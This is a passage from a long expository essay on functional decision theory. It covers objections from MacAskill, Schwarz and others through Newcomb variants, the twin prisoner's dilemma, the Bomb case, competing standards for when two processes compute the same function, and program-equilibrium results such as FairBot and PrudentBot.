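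Some defenders of FDT concede that it takes both boxes more often than they would like, and that toy versions of it do so in problems where the agent can simulate the predictor. They treat MacAskill's cases as requirements for a future theory of counterfactuals, which should deliver one-boxing first against strong predictors and then against weaker ones. That is a reasonable research plan, but it is in tension with Demski's suggestion, because if two-boxing is right when the predictor looks up nationality, the future theory has nothing to fix in that case.

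### The Scots and the fairy tale

Another reply to MacAskill is that a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality might still be weakly linked to her decision function. Scots presumably choose as they do for some reason. Suppose that 10% of Scots, including the agent, grew up with a particular fairy tale, and that it influenced her decision to take both boxes. If she had taken one box, the others who grew up with the tale might have done so too, and the predictor's information about Scots would then have been slightly different.

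Whether this matters depends on how the predictor uses the information. Suppose she looks up what most Scots do and predicts the same for each of them. 45% of the population take one box, 45% take both, and the remaining 10% are those who know the tale. If that 10% take one box, the predictor sees a 55% majority for one-boxing and fills the box for every Scot. If they take both, she leaves it empty. An FDT agent who believes all this takes one box. If instead 30% take one box and 60% take both, the tale's readers can't change the majority, so the agent takes both.

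If the agent doesn't know the figures, a chance above one in 1,000 that her group determines the prediction is enough to favor one-boxing, because taking one box costs her $1,000 and gains her $1,000,000 if the group does. A weak link between her choice and the prediction can therefore support one-boxing even though the predictor knows almost nothing about her.

The reply assumes that the other readers would have chosen differently if she had, but it is not obvious why they would. A childhood story is a common cause of many people's choices, like the lesion in the smoking problem, and FDT's proponents hold the lesion fixed. They could answer that the tale gives its readers a reason they all weigh the same way, so that one pattern of reasoning produces all of their choices. If the tale only leaves its readers with a vague liking for full hands, it resembles the lesion. The example doesn't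 specify which way the tale works.

### A gene test and a simulation that always agree

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, tries to show that FDT treats differences between prediction methods as important even when they don't affect the predictions. The essay uses smaller payoffs, with $1,000 in one box and either $3,000 or nothing in the other, depending on the prediction. A gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, although two-boxing does not cause the gene.

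In one case, the predictor checks for the gene and puts in the $3,000 only if the agent lacks it. In the other, the predictor runs a simulation of the agent that is 99.9% accurate and puts in the $3,000 only if the simulation takes one box. The simulation is wrong exactly when the gene and the agent's choice don't match, so the two methods always produce the same prediction. According to Bentham's Bulldog, an FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor tests for the gene and one box when she runs the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a person's choice should not depend on which method the predictor used if both always produce the same predictions.

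To support this principle, Bentham's Bulldog imagines that both predictors work at once. Each sends a signal, and whichever signal arrives first determines how much money goes into the box. The signals always agree, so the order of arrival has no effect on the money, and it seems absurd for the agent to care which comes first.

Several readers replied that an FDT agent would take both boxes in both cases. If someone with the gene takes one box, her choice doesn't match her gene, so by stipulation the simulation is wrong about her and must have predicted two boxes. If she takes both, the simulation is right and has also predicted two boxes. So the prediction for a carrier is "both boxes" whatever she does, and by the same reasoning the prediction for a non-carrier is always "one box". Since the prediction depends only on the gene and isn't linked to the choice, two-boxing is better by $1,000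 in both cases.

The dispute is over which choices the word "always" covers. The readers take it to cover every choice the agent might make, but Bentham's Bulldog needs it to cover only the choices people in fact make. Suppose a carrier in fact takes both boxes, and the simulation really does compute her decision function. If the function's output had been "one box", the simulation would have predicted one box, while the gene test would still have predicted two. The methods would have disagreed, although they never do in the record. On this reading, one-boxing is worth 0.999 × $3,000 = $2,997 with the simulation, and two-boxing is worth 0.001 × $3,000 + $1,000 = $1,003. The agent takes one box with the simulation and both with the gene test, as Bentham's Bulldog expected.

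An experiment could distinguish the two readings. Before the predictor makes her predictions, someone persuades a random half of the carriers to take one box. A gene test will still predict two-boxing for every carrier, but a genuine simulation will predict one-boxing for those who were persuaded. If the simulation still predicts two-boxing for every carrier, it isn't tracking their decisions, and an FDT agent should treat it as a gene test.

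If we read the case as Bentham's Bulldog does, FDT violates the principle about equivalent predictions. But a CDT agent also cares about differences that never appear in a record. Suppose a lamp has come on every evening just as somebody pressed a switch. The switch might be wired to the lamp, or a timer might have turned the lamp on at the same moment each time. Both arrangements fit the record, but a CDT agent who wants light has a reason to press the switch only if it is wired to the lamp. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that the wired lamp responds to the press, whereas both predictors sent their signals before the agent chose. That difference is real, but CDT and FDT disagree about whether it matters in the original problem.

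The version of the essay on the blogger's own site no longer contains the two cases, but it still lists as a problem for FDT that the agent's choice would depend on which of two perfectly correlated methods the predictor used.

### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT treats a predictor too differently from a blind process. In his first case, a physical process, S, works like the lesion in the smoking problem. It gives some people a tendency to take one box and also puts the money in their opaque boxes. There is no predictor, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. In the second case, another person looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in herself. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, and he finds it arbitrary that routing the influence through another person should matter so much. He also asks about intermediate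 cases, in which the person only partly understands the implications of what she is doing.

FDT's defenders can reject the answer he expects, because a person who only checks whether S is present is doing the same thing as a predictor who checks for a gene. The FDT agent can therefore take both boxes in both versions. Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar variant of the smoking lesion, in which an algorithm checks for the lesion, damages the health of people who have it and makes them likelier to smoke. The essay treats refusing to smoke there as contrary to the spirit of FDT. Adding an observer or an algorithm to the causal chain does not by itself create subjunctive dependence.

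This answer works less well when the observer has more to look at. If S were a complete record of the agent's brain, and the observer worked through it to find out what the agent would decide, she would be simulating the agent. MacAskill's other version of the objection uses a sequence of cases in which S becomes slightly more complicated and more like a predictor each time, until it is one. Somewhere in the sequence, the FDT verdict must change from two boxes to one. MacAskill thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could affect what the agent ought to do.

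Defenders reply that every theory of expected utility has thresholds. If one option is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change can reverse their order, and nobody takes this as an objection to comparing expected values. But a threshold is harmless only when the options are about equally good near it. They aren't if the link is all or nothing and the agent knows which case she is in, because her advantage from one-boxing then jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 between two neighbouring cases.

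The reply does work if the agent's link credence, q, rises gradually along the sequence. The advantage of one-boxing is then 980,000q − 1,000 dollars, which rises with q and passes zero at q = 1/980. Near that point, a wrong choice loses her almost nothing. Uncertainty about where the link begins therefore turns the jump into an ordinary threshold, but only in the agent's own calculation. MacAskill can still ask whether there is a fact about where the link begins for her to be uncertain about.

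CDT's defenders face a similar problem. Suppose a coin determines how the predictor fills box B. On heads, she fills it after watching the agent choose. On tails, she fills it beforehand, based on a prediction. Her error rate is 1% either way, so the match rate is always 99%, but the agent's choice affects the contents only on heads. A CDT agent takes one box if the chance of heads is above 1/980 and both if it is below. A slight change in the coin's bias can therefore reverse the agent's verdict, even though the evidential relation between the act and the money stays the same. If the agent learns how the coin landed, the advantage of one-boxing is greater on heads than on tails by the same $980,000.

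So neither a reversal nor a jump is enough to refute a theory. MacAskill's sequence is still a bigger problem for FDT than the coin is for CDT. A causal theorist can point to the difference between heads and tails, which is that on heads the agent chooses first and the choice influences the person who fills the box. Functional theorists have no agreed way to say which small addition to S creates the link.

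### A range of predictors

In July 2026, one defender accepted that the verdict changes and argued that it should do so more than once. His "pragmatic" version of FDT gives the CDT answer unless the agent can find, check and exploit a correspondence between her own decision process and something else in the world. The verdict then depends on both the predictor's ability and the agent's:

- A predictor who looks only at nationality gives the agent nothing to exploit, so she takes both boxes. A Scot who takes one box is treating the predictor as cleverer than she is. If Scots realise this, they can take both boxes while the predictor still expects one-boxing, and leave with $1,001,000.
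- A shrewd person with a good instinct for character has some connection to the agent's decision process, but a limited one. The agent would like to be someone who takes one box only if the predictor is sharp enough to notice. This is difficult to convey, so she usually takes both boxes, and the predictor usually expects it.
- A predictor who fully simulates the agent gives her a correspondence that she can easily exploit, so she takes one box.
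- If the agent becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to take one box there and both boxes in reality.

The agent takes both boxes at each end of this range, but for different reasons. At one end, the predictor looks up her nationality, so the prediction doesn't depend on her decision at all. At the other, she can recognise the simulation, so she can make it decide differently from her.

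The verdict on the shrewd person is doubtful with the standard payoffs. If being a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, the agent's expected gain exceeds the $1,000 she gives up. A good judge of character would surely do better than that. The agent should therefore one-box even against predictors much less accurate than a perfect simulator, unless the prize is much smaller than $1,000,000 or the person's instinct responds to her general manner rather than to how she decides.

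The match rate does not stay fixed across the range either. Once Scots start taking both boxes, the predictor who expects them to take one is wrong about all of them. The agent who recognises the simulation also makes the simulation's prediction wrong every time. In these two cases the predictor's record gets worse as people exploit her method, so an observer could eventually see that something had changed. In MacAskill's sequence the success rate can stay at 99% throughout, and an observer who saw only the choices and the money could not tell where the verdict was supposed to change.

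## When two processes compute the same function

In MacAskill's sequence, FDT's verdict changes at the point where a process starts to compute the agent's decision function. Locating that point requires a standard for when two processes compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of "the same function" but don't supply a standard, and there are several candidates.

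In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent cooperates only if she thinks her twin's act depends on her decision function. She will therefore defect against some twins under a strict standard for when two processes compute the same function, but cooperate with them under a looser one.

### Five standards

Two players might count as computing the same function if they have the same:

- physical state, down to the last particle
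- source code, on whatever hardware it runs
- input-output behaviour, so that they would respond alike to every possible input
- output in this one decision
- decision theory, whatever else differs between them

Each pair of players below meets one of these standards and fails another.

| Players | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One program on two makes of computer | Source code | Physical state |
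| Two programs by different authors that respond alike to every input | Input-output behaviour | Source code |
| Two people who act alike in this dilemma but not in others | Output in this decision | Input-output behaviour |
| Two FDT agents with different beliefs about each other | Decision theory | Output in this decision |

In each row, the FDT agent cooperates if the features the players share are enough to link them, and defects if a link would also require the features that differ to be the same.

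Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, so they don't require the same physical state or the same code. In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so their definition, read literally, is the input-output standard. But writers on FDT often say "algorithm" instead of "function", and an algorithm is a particular method. Bubble sort and quicksort, for example, are different algorithms that put any list into the same order. Two players who reach the same decisions by different methods compute the same function but don't run the same algorithm.

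The input-output standard also seems too strict in some cases. Two people might reason identically about prisoner's dilemmas but differently about restaurants, and that difference seems irrelevant. Predictors raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor might use a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Notes about how the agent will choose between two boxes don't reproduce the rest of her behaviour, so the link between the prediction and her choice has to rest on something narrower than complete equivalence.

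However, agreement on this one decision is not enough. Suppose the other player is a machine that always cooperates. If the agent cooperates, their outputs agree, but the machine would have cooperated anyway. She gets $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000 by defecting. She needs to know whether the other player's output would still match hers if hers were different, and she can't learn that from the two actual outputs.

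Sharing a decision theory isn't enough either. Suppose one FDT agent thinks the two agents' decisions are likely to be linked, and the other thinks a link is almost impossible. The first cooperates, the second defects, and the first gets nothing.

### Procreation

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, reads them in *On Functional Decision Theory* as using something close to the decision-theory standard. On his reading, an FDT agent considering an act supposes that FDT in general recommends it, not only that she is disposed to choose it. If so, when she imagines choosing differently, she imagines every FDT agent who faces the same problem choosing differently too.

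Schwarz illustrates the consequences with a case he calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man values existing, even miserably. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children, and his life is much worse than a CDT agent's would be.

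Schwarz gives no figures, but we can add some. Let a life without children be worth 100 to the man, a life with them 20, and never existing 0. Suppose he is 90% sure that his father's choice depends on the same function as his own. If the function's output is "no children", he has a 10% chance of existing, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the output is "children", he exists for certain and gets 20, so he has children. If instead only his own procedure varies, having no children is worth 100, so he has none.

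Pointing out that the father was a different person may not be enough for a functional decision theorist to break the link. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as rules and methods that take a set of beliefs and goals and select an action. If the father had the same beliefs and goals as his son, he gave the same function the same input, and the link survives even on the input-output standard. His input was different if he expected to enjoy fatherhood. It is unclear whether "exactly the same choice" covers beliefs and goals as well as circumstances.

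Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a more modest supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". This could be true or false without any change in mathematics, and it doesn't imply that other people who follow FDT are agents of that kind. But the agent would still need a standard of sameness to decide which other people are of her kind.

A reader replied to Schwarz that the case is impossible. If every ancestor followed FDT and had children only because his own father had, nothing explains why the first ancestor had children. Schwarz answered that he hadn't meant the case to be deterministic, so the father is only likely to have chosen as the son does. The family could also have begun with a man who wrongly believed that his father followed FDT.

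### The foreign calculator

A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about what function a physical process computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign land that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If we enter 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336.

If the minus sign means what it usually means, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, and its algorithm differs from ours. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the displays. He concludes that the same is true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. She should take one box on one interpretation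 of the simulation and both boxes on another, and nothing makes either interpretation correct.

The calculator example doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the foreign calculator's display varies with the sum on both interpretations. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, that calculator would show −3159, whatever the minus sign means.

We can test the point with a twin built on the same plan, whose procedure prints "defect" whenever the agent's prints "cooperate", and vice versa. A machine then turns the twin's printed word into an act. If the machine cooperates when it receives "defect", the twins differ only in notation and always act alike, so the FDT agent cooperates and gets $1,000,000. If it defects when it receives "defect", the twin always does the opposite of what she does. Cooperating then gets her nothing and defecting gets her $1,001,000, so she defects. Which act she should choose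 depends on the machine's wiring, which she can inspect, so she doesn't need to know what the word means to her twin.

One reader of the *Critique* made a similar reply. Suppose the simulation speaks French and outputs "deux boîtes" when the agent outputs "two boxes". The agent can treat the French and English words as equivalent because both have the same effect on the money. She and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption. These differences would matter if the payoffs depended on them, but in Newcomb's problem they don't.

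Other defenders of FDT propose a test that doesn't use interpretation, which is whether knowing one output helps the agent work out the other. The test is trivial for calculators, since anyone can do the sum directly, but it is useful to an agent who hasn't yet decided. Suppose she is a program in a red room and her twin is one in a blue room, and their programming languages differ only in that capital and small letters have swapped roles. She considers a sequence of steps by which her program would cooperate. If the program treats the two colours alike, she can exchange "red" and "blue" throughout and the sequence will still be valid. Translating it into the other language doesn't change the output either. She can therefore prove that if she cooperates, her twin does too.

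This argument distinguishes her twin from the gene that correlates with two-boxing. She can infer something about her genes from her choice only by using statistics about other people, because studying her own program would not reveal a gene. But the proof requires her to know both programs, and nobody knows another person that well.

### The US economy

MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are usually many such mappings. Under one of these mappings, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and the difference in the economy's value could easily outweigh the contents of the two boxes.

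A rough count shows how much depends on the mappings we allow. Suppose the agent's decision function chooses between two acts in ten situations and chooses each act five times. Suppose also that an unrelated price is equally likely to rise or fall on each of ten days.

- If we decide in advance which day stands for which situation, and whether a rise or a fall stands for each act, the price matches her function with probability 1/1,024.
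- If we can pair days with situations after seeing the prices, it matches whenever it rose on exactly five days. The probability of that is 252/1,024, or about 25%.
- If there is only one situation and we choose the labels afterwards, it always matches.

A mapping constructed after the event is therefore no evidence of a link. Even if we fix the labels in advance, about 1,000 out of a million unrelated prices would match the agent in all ten situations by chance. Twenty more situations would probably rule out all of them, but in a one-shot dilemma those situations have to come from the agent's past choices or from hypothetical ones.

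In comments below the *Critique*, Abram Demski agreed that a good account mustn't link the agent to the economy, and he called this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he argued that people other than functional decision theorists also need facts about computation. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are running, and that physical facts matter only because they determine the computations. He also needs facts about computation to reason about which of several observers he might be. In his view, anyone who denies that there are such facts has to give up the computational view of the mind.

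This is a good reply to people who already hold that view. But it doesn't help the FDT agent choose, because the agent can believe there is a fact without knowing what it is. A critic can also reject the computational view, and a CDT agent can choose between the boxes without taking a position on it. Demski also replies that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, so the dependencies could be subjective too. He concedes that the additional indeterminacy is still a drawback.

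### A procedure without a standard

The pragmatic version of FDT from July 2026 does without any abstract standard of sameness. The agent follows four steps:

1. She works out what a CDT agent would do and what payoff to expect from it. This act is her default.
2. She searches for likely mappings between her decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each mapping, she finds the decision function that would pay best if the other process changed along with hers. She weights the result by the probability that the mapping is true. With the remaining probability, the other process behaves as causal reasoning predicts.
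4. She acts on the best mapping if it beats the default. Otherwise, she does what a CDT agent would do.

More exactly, let f be the agent's function, g the other process's function, and φ a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs. The two functions match if g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every input x that the relabelling covers. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. The second step therefore finds a match without anyone having to decide whether the foreign calculator really adds. But if no payoff depends on either display, the agent gains nothing by acting on the match, and she keeps her default.

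A copy in the twin dilemma gives the agent something to gain. Suppose she expects the copy to defect by default.

1. A CDT agent would defect, for $1,000.
2. The agent finds the mapping "my copy does what I do" and gives it probability p.
3. Under this mapping, the best output is "cooperate". It is worth p × $1,000,000, because she gets nothing if the mapping is false and the copy defects.
4. This beats the default if p is above 0.1%. At p = 50%, she compares $500,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

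The comparison with the default can go wrong if she starts out confident that her copy will cooperate. At 99.95% confidence, a CDT agent values defecting at 0.9995 × $1,001,000 + 0.0005 × $1,000 = $1,000,500. No mapping on which the two act alike can give a higher value, because each can then get at most $1,000,000. Taken literally, the procedure makes her defect even if she is certain that her copy will do the same. To avoid this, she would have to evaluate the default act under the mapping too, which reduces its value to $1,000.

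The procedure deals with the economy by requiring a mapping that the agent can use to understand how changes in her decisions affect the economy and how those effects change her payoff. According to the author, nobody has proposed a plausible mapping of this kind. A mapping can be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer and have nothing else in common.

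The author recommends checking a mapping in ordinary ways. Two computers running the same code will give the same output unless something interferes, such as a hardware fault or a timing difference. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can test it on a wide range of inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If a predictor claims a good record, she can ask for a randomised trial.

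As a result, the right act depends partly on how good the agent is at finding mappings, and the author accepts this. Suppose Vera and Nora each face a twin, and each twin is equally similar to its counterpart. Vera finds a mapping, gives it a probability of 90% and cooperates. Nora finds none and defects. According to the author, both have decided correctly.

In one way, this is no stranger than ordinary ignorance, since a doctor who has no evidence that a drug works is right not to prescribe it. But whether the drug works doesn't depend on what the doctor knows, and the pragmatic agent's evidence must likewise be about a fact that doesn't depend on what she knows. In the third step, she weights a mapping by the probability that it is true. Almost any two processes match under some relabelling, so "true" has to mean that the other process would still match hers if her output were different.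 The procedure gives her ways to look for evidence of this, but it doesn't explain what makes it true.

The agent's ability can also affect whether a mapping holds. If Vera plays against Nora, Nora finds no mapping and defects, so Vera gets nothing for cooperating. A mapping between their choices would have held only if both of them had found it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied a version of the dilemma in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before they choose, so each player can check the other exactly. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard.

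In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $1,000,000 with the payoffs used here. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other's program defects and she gets at most $1,000. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that players in such games can reach any outcome of the original game in equilibrium, provided it gives each of them at least as much as the others could hold her down to. Mutual defection meets this condition too, so access to each other's code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

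Tennenholtz's program applies the source-code standard and is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program defects against a copy of itself that differs only in a comment, which has no effect on what the copy does.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) searched for proofs instead of comparing texts. They call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

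Barasz and colleagues give a proof, originally due to Vladimir Slepnev, that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, since each FairBot's move depends on finding a proof about the other, and mutual defection also seems consistent. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, a proof of B makes A true.
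2. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both statements true. The proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
3. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
4. The system can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being the same, so FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems.

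FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the extra $1,000 it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
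| Version of itself in another language | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other although they don't compute the same function, since only FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Each relies on a proof about what the other will do in this encounter, so mutual cooperation doesn't require any of the stricter standards of sameness. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because it also checks what its opponent would do against another program.

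An agent who knows that two programs compute the same function still can't assume that a third party will respond to them in the same way. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot have different code but respond identically to every opponent. However, an opponent that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else exploits JustBot, because JustBot cooperates with it.

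A program can also deal with differences in code by simulating its opponent instead of using proofs. If the opponent simulates it in return, the simulations may never finish. Later designs avoid this problem, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation-based programs can't achieve all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's general result unless they share a source of randomness.

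These results don't show that FDT is correct. Someone who follows CDT can submit CliqueBot or FairBot too, because the program she submits causally affects what her opponent's program does. In the twin dilemma, neither player reads the other's code, so the problem statement has to supply the information that the programs get by reading. Barasz and colleagues also caution that their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations, and they see only the slightest analogy with people's ability to read one another.

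## What the copy sees and how the agent came to face the choice

Two copies of one program can act differently if they receive different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares deny only that a decision function could give one output today and another tomorrow "on the same input". A calculator that always shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can show a different number for a different sum. So if the agent and her copy see different things, an FDT agent needs a further reason to expect their acts to match.

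### Twins in different rooms

The program in the red room and its twin in the blue room have such a reason, because swapping the colours turns a proof about one into a proof about the other. This works only if the swap leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

As long as the program treats the colours alike, the agent can only choose between cooperating in both rooms and defecting in both. She would get $1,001,000 if her decision function output "defect" in a red room and "cooperate" in a blue one. But if that thought leads her to defect, the same thought with the colours exchanged leads her twin to defect too, and each gets $1,000.

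A difference in payoffs can remove the dependence between the two players' choices. Suppose the player in the blue room gets an extra $2,000,000 for defecting. She gets at least $2,001,000 if she defects and at most $1,000,000 if she cooperates, so the shared function outputs "defect" in the blue room whatever it outputs in the red one. An agent in the red room who knows this would get nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting, so she defects.

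A difference in information can do the same. Suppose the payoffs are equal, but a note in the blue room falsely claims that the other player is a machine that always cooperates. An FDT agent defects if she believes the note. If the agent in the red room knows about the note, she defects as well. If she doesn't, she cooperates and gets nothing, although she and her twin have the same decision function.

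Names can matter too. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs with the same code, except for a comment that gives each program's name and that both can read. If they play the twin dilemma, their names work like the colours of the rooms. But suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem announces that she simulated Alice and filled box B for both players according to what the simulation did. Alice takes one box. Bob can work this out, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000. Exchanging the names would change this problem, because the predictor simulated only Alice. If Bob's program ignores the name, however, he does whatever Alice does and gets $1,000,000.

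### Which choice the predictor predicts

A predictor's model of the agent may also see something that the agent doesn't. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. In Schwarz's version, a demon puts the million in the right-hand box if it has predicted that the participant will take only that box. But the participant's choice might depend on whether she sees a full box or an empty one, so she has four possible policies, or rules that pair each observation with an act.

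| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Prediction that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | "One box" |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | "Both boxes" |
| One box | Both boxes | Either |
| Both boxes | One box | Neither |

If the participant takes one box only when she sees the million, the demon can fill the box or leave it empty and be right either way. If she takes one box only when the million is missing, no demon can predict her correctly. The problem therefore has to specify which observation the prediction is about.

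Suppose the demon predicts, with 99% accuracy, what the participant would do on seeing a full box, and the participant takes both boxes whenever she sees an empty one. Her policy for a full box then has these expected payoffs:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that is best according to the probabilities she held before she observed anything, so she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. An FDT agent does the same, because she doesn't condition on what she sees either.

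Schwarz thinks she should take both boxes, since she can see that this gets her $1,000 more. He makes the same complaint about FDT's advice to an agent who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and rarely threatens people who would refuse. An FDT agent refuses for this reason. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of her options. He calls FDT's advice insane, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

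### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes a similar objection with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the prediction was Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If the prediction was Left, the predictor put nothing there.

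The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that she will never meet another agent or have her acts predicted again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that she will burn to death. She reasons that if her algorithm were to output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

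One commenter on the *Critique* pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty box on the left, it takes Left, which is free and safe, so the predictor puts no bomb there. The agent can then see a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. The predictor never computed what the agent's function outputs on seeing a bomb, so only the agent's own act depends on that output. She would die if she took Left and pay $100 if she took Right, so FDT and UDT agents both take Right.

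Now suppose the simulation sees a bomb on the left, as the agent does. The prediction then depends on her decision function's output when the input is a bomb on the left. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

- If the output is "Left", she almost always finds an empty box and pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases she finds a bomb and burns, so her average loss is D/10²⁴.
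- If the output is "Right", she almost always finds a bomb and pays $100.

She takes Left unless D is more than about $10²⁶. MacAskill's account of what an FDT agent does is therefore correct only if the simulation sees the bomb.

Another commenter suspected that the numbers bias people against FDT. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the predictor's error rate. At a 1% error rate, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. A critic who still thinks the agent should pay $100 when she sees the fine can't be reacting only to a tiny chance of a horrible death.

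*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Soares's exchange with an anonymous correspondent, specifies what the predictor's model sees in the termite letter problem. To find out what the agent would do, the predictor imagines her holding the letter in a house without termites. An agent who really holds the letter therefore has the same input as the imagined one, and her refusal stops the predictor from sending letters to houses without termites.

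### Whose outcomes count

If the simulation sees exactly what the agent sees, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. The commenter who raised the ambiguity in Bomb argued that what she should do depends on whom she cares about. Taking Left burns her if she is the real person, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, because she will stop existing as soon as she chooses. So an agent who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, takes Right. If, as the simulation, she would also care about the real person, she has a reason to take Left, because that would save the real person $100. A CDT agent could act on this reason too.

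A UDT agent can't have purely self-regarding preferences of this kind, because she assigns values to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such preferences. Somebody replied that even a self-regarding person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter answered that she hadn't bound herself, so given her preferences it was rational to take Right.

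A milder example shows how an agent's preferences can change the answer. Suppose a machine copies a woman and then picks one of the two people at random. The person picked can keep one scoop of ice cream or give the other person two scoops. If the woman cares only about herself, then before the copying she prefers a policy of giving, which gets her one scoop on average, to a policy of keeping, which gets her half a scoop. Once the machine has picked her, she prefers to keep, because keeping gets her one scoop and giving gets her none. If she cares equally about both people, she prefers giving at both times.

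The FDT agent in the twin dilemma cooperates for her own gain and doesn't have to care about her twin. Schwarz points out that if she does care, she faces a different game. If she cares about the twin's money as much as her own, she compares the totals for both players.

| Total for both players | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |

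Cooperating is now better in both columns, so a CDT agent cooperates even if the two choices aren't linked. Defecting gains her $1,000 and costs her twin $1,000,000, so cooperating dominates as long as she values a dollar for her twin at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. The problem can test whether FDT agents cooperate for a different reason than considerate CDT agents only if it specifies that the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about.

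Schwarz thinks we could design successful agents for a world like ours by building CDT agents who care about others. These agents would cooperate with their twins but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where leaving the $1,000 benefits nobody else.

### The need for a construction

In comments on the *Critique*, Abram Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. The construction fixes the probability of each situation an agent might face, and he wants to judge agents by how well they do on average across all those situations.

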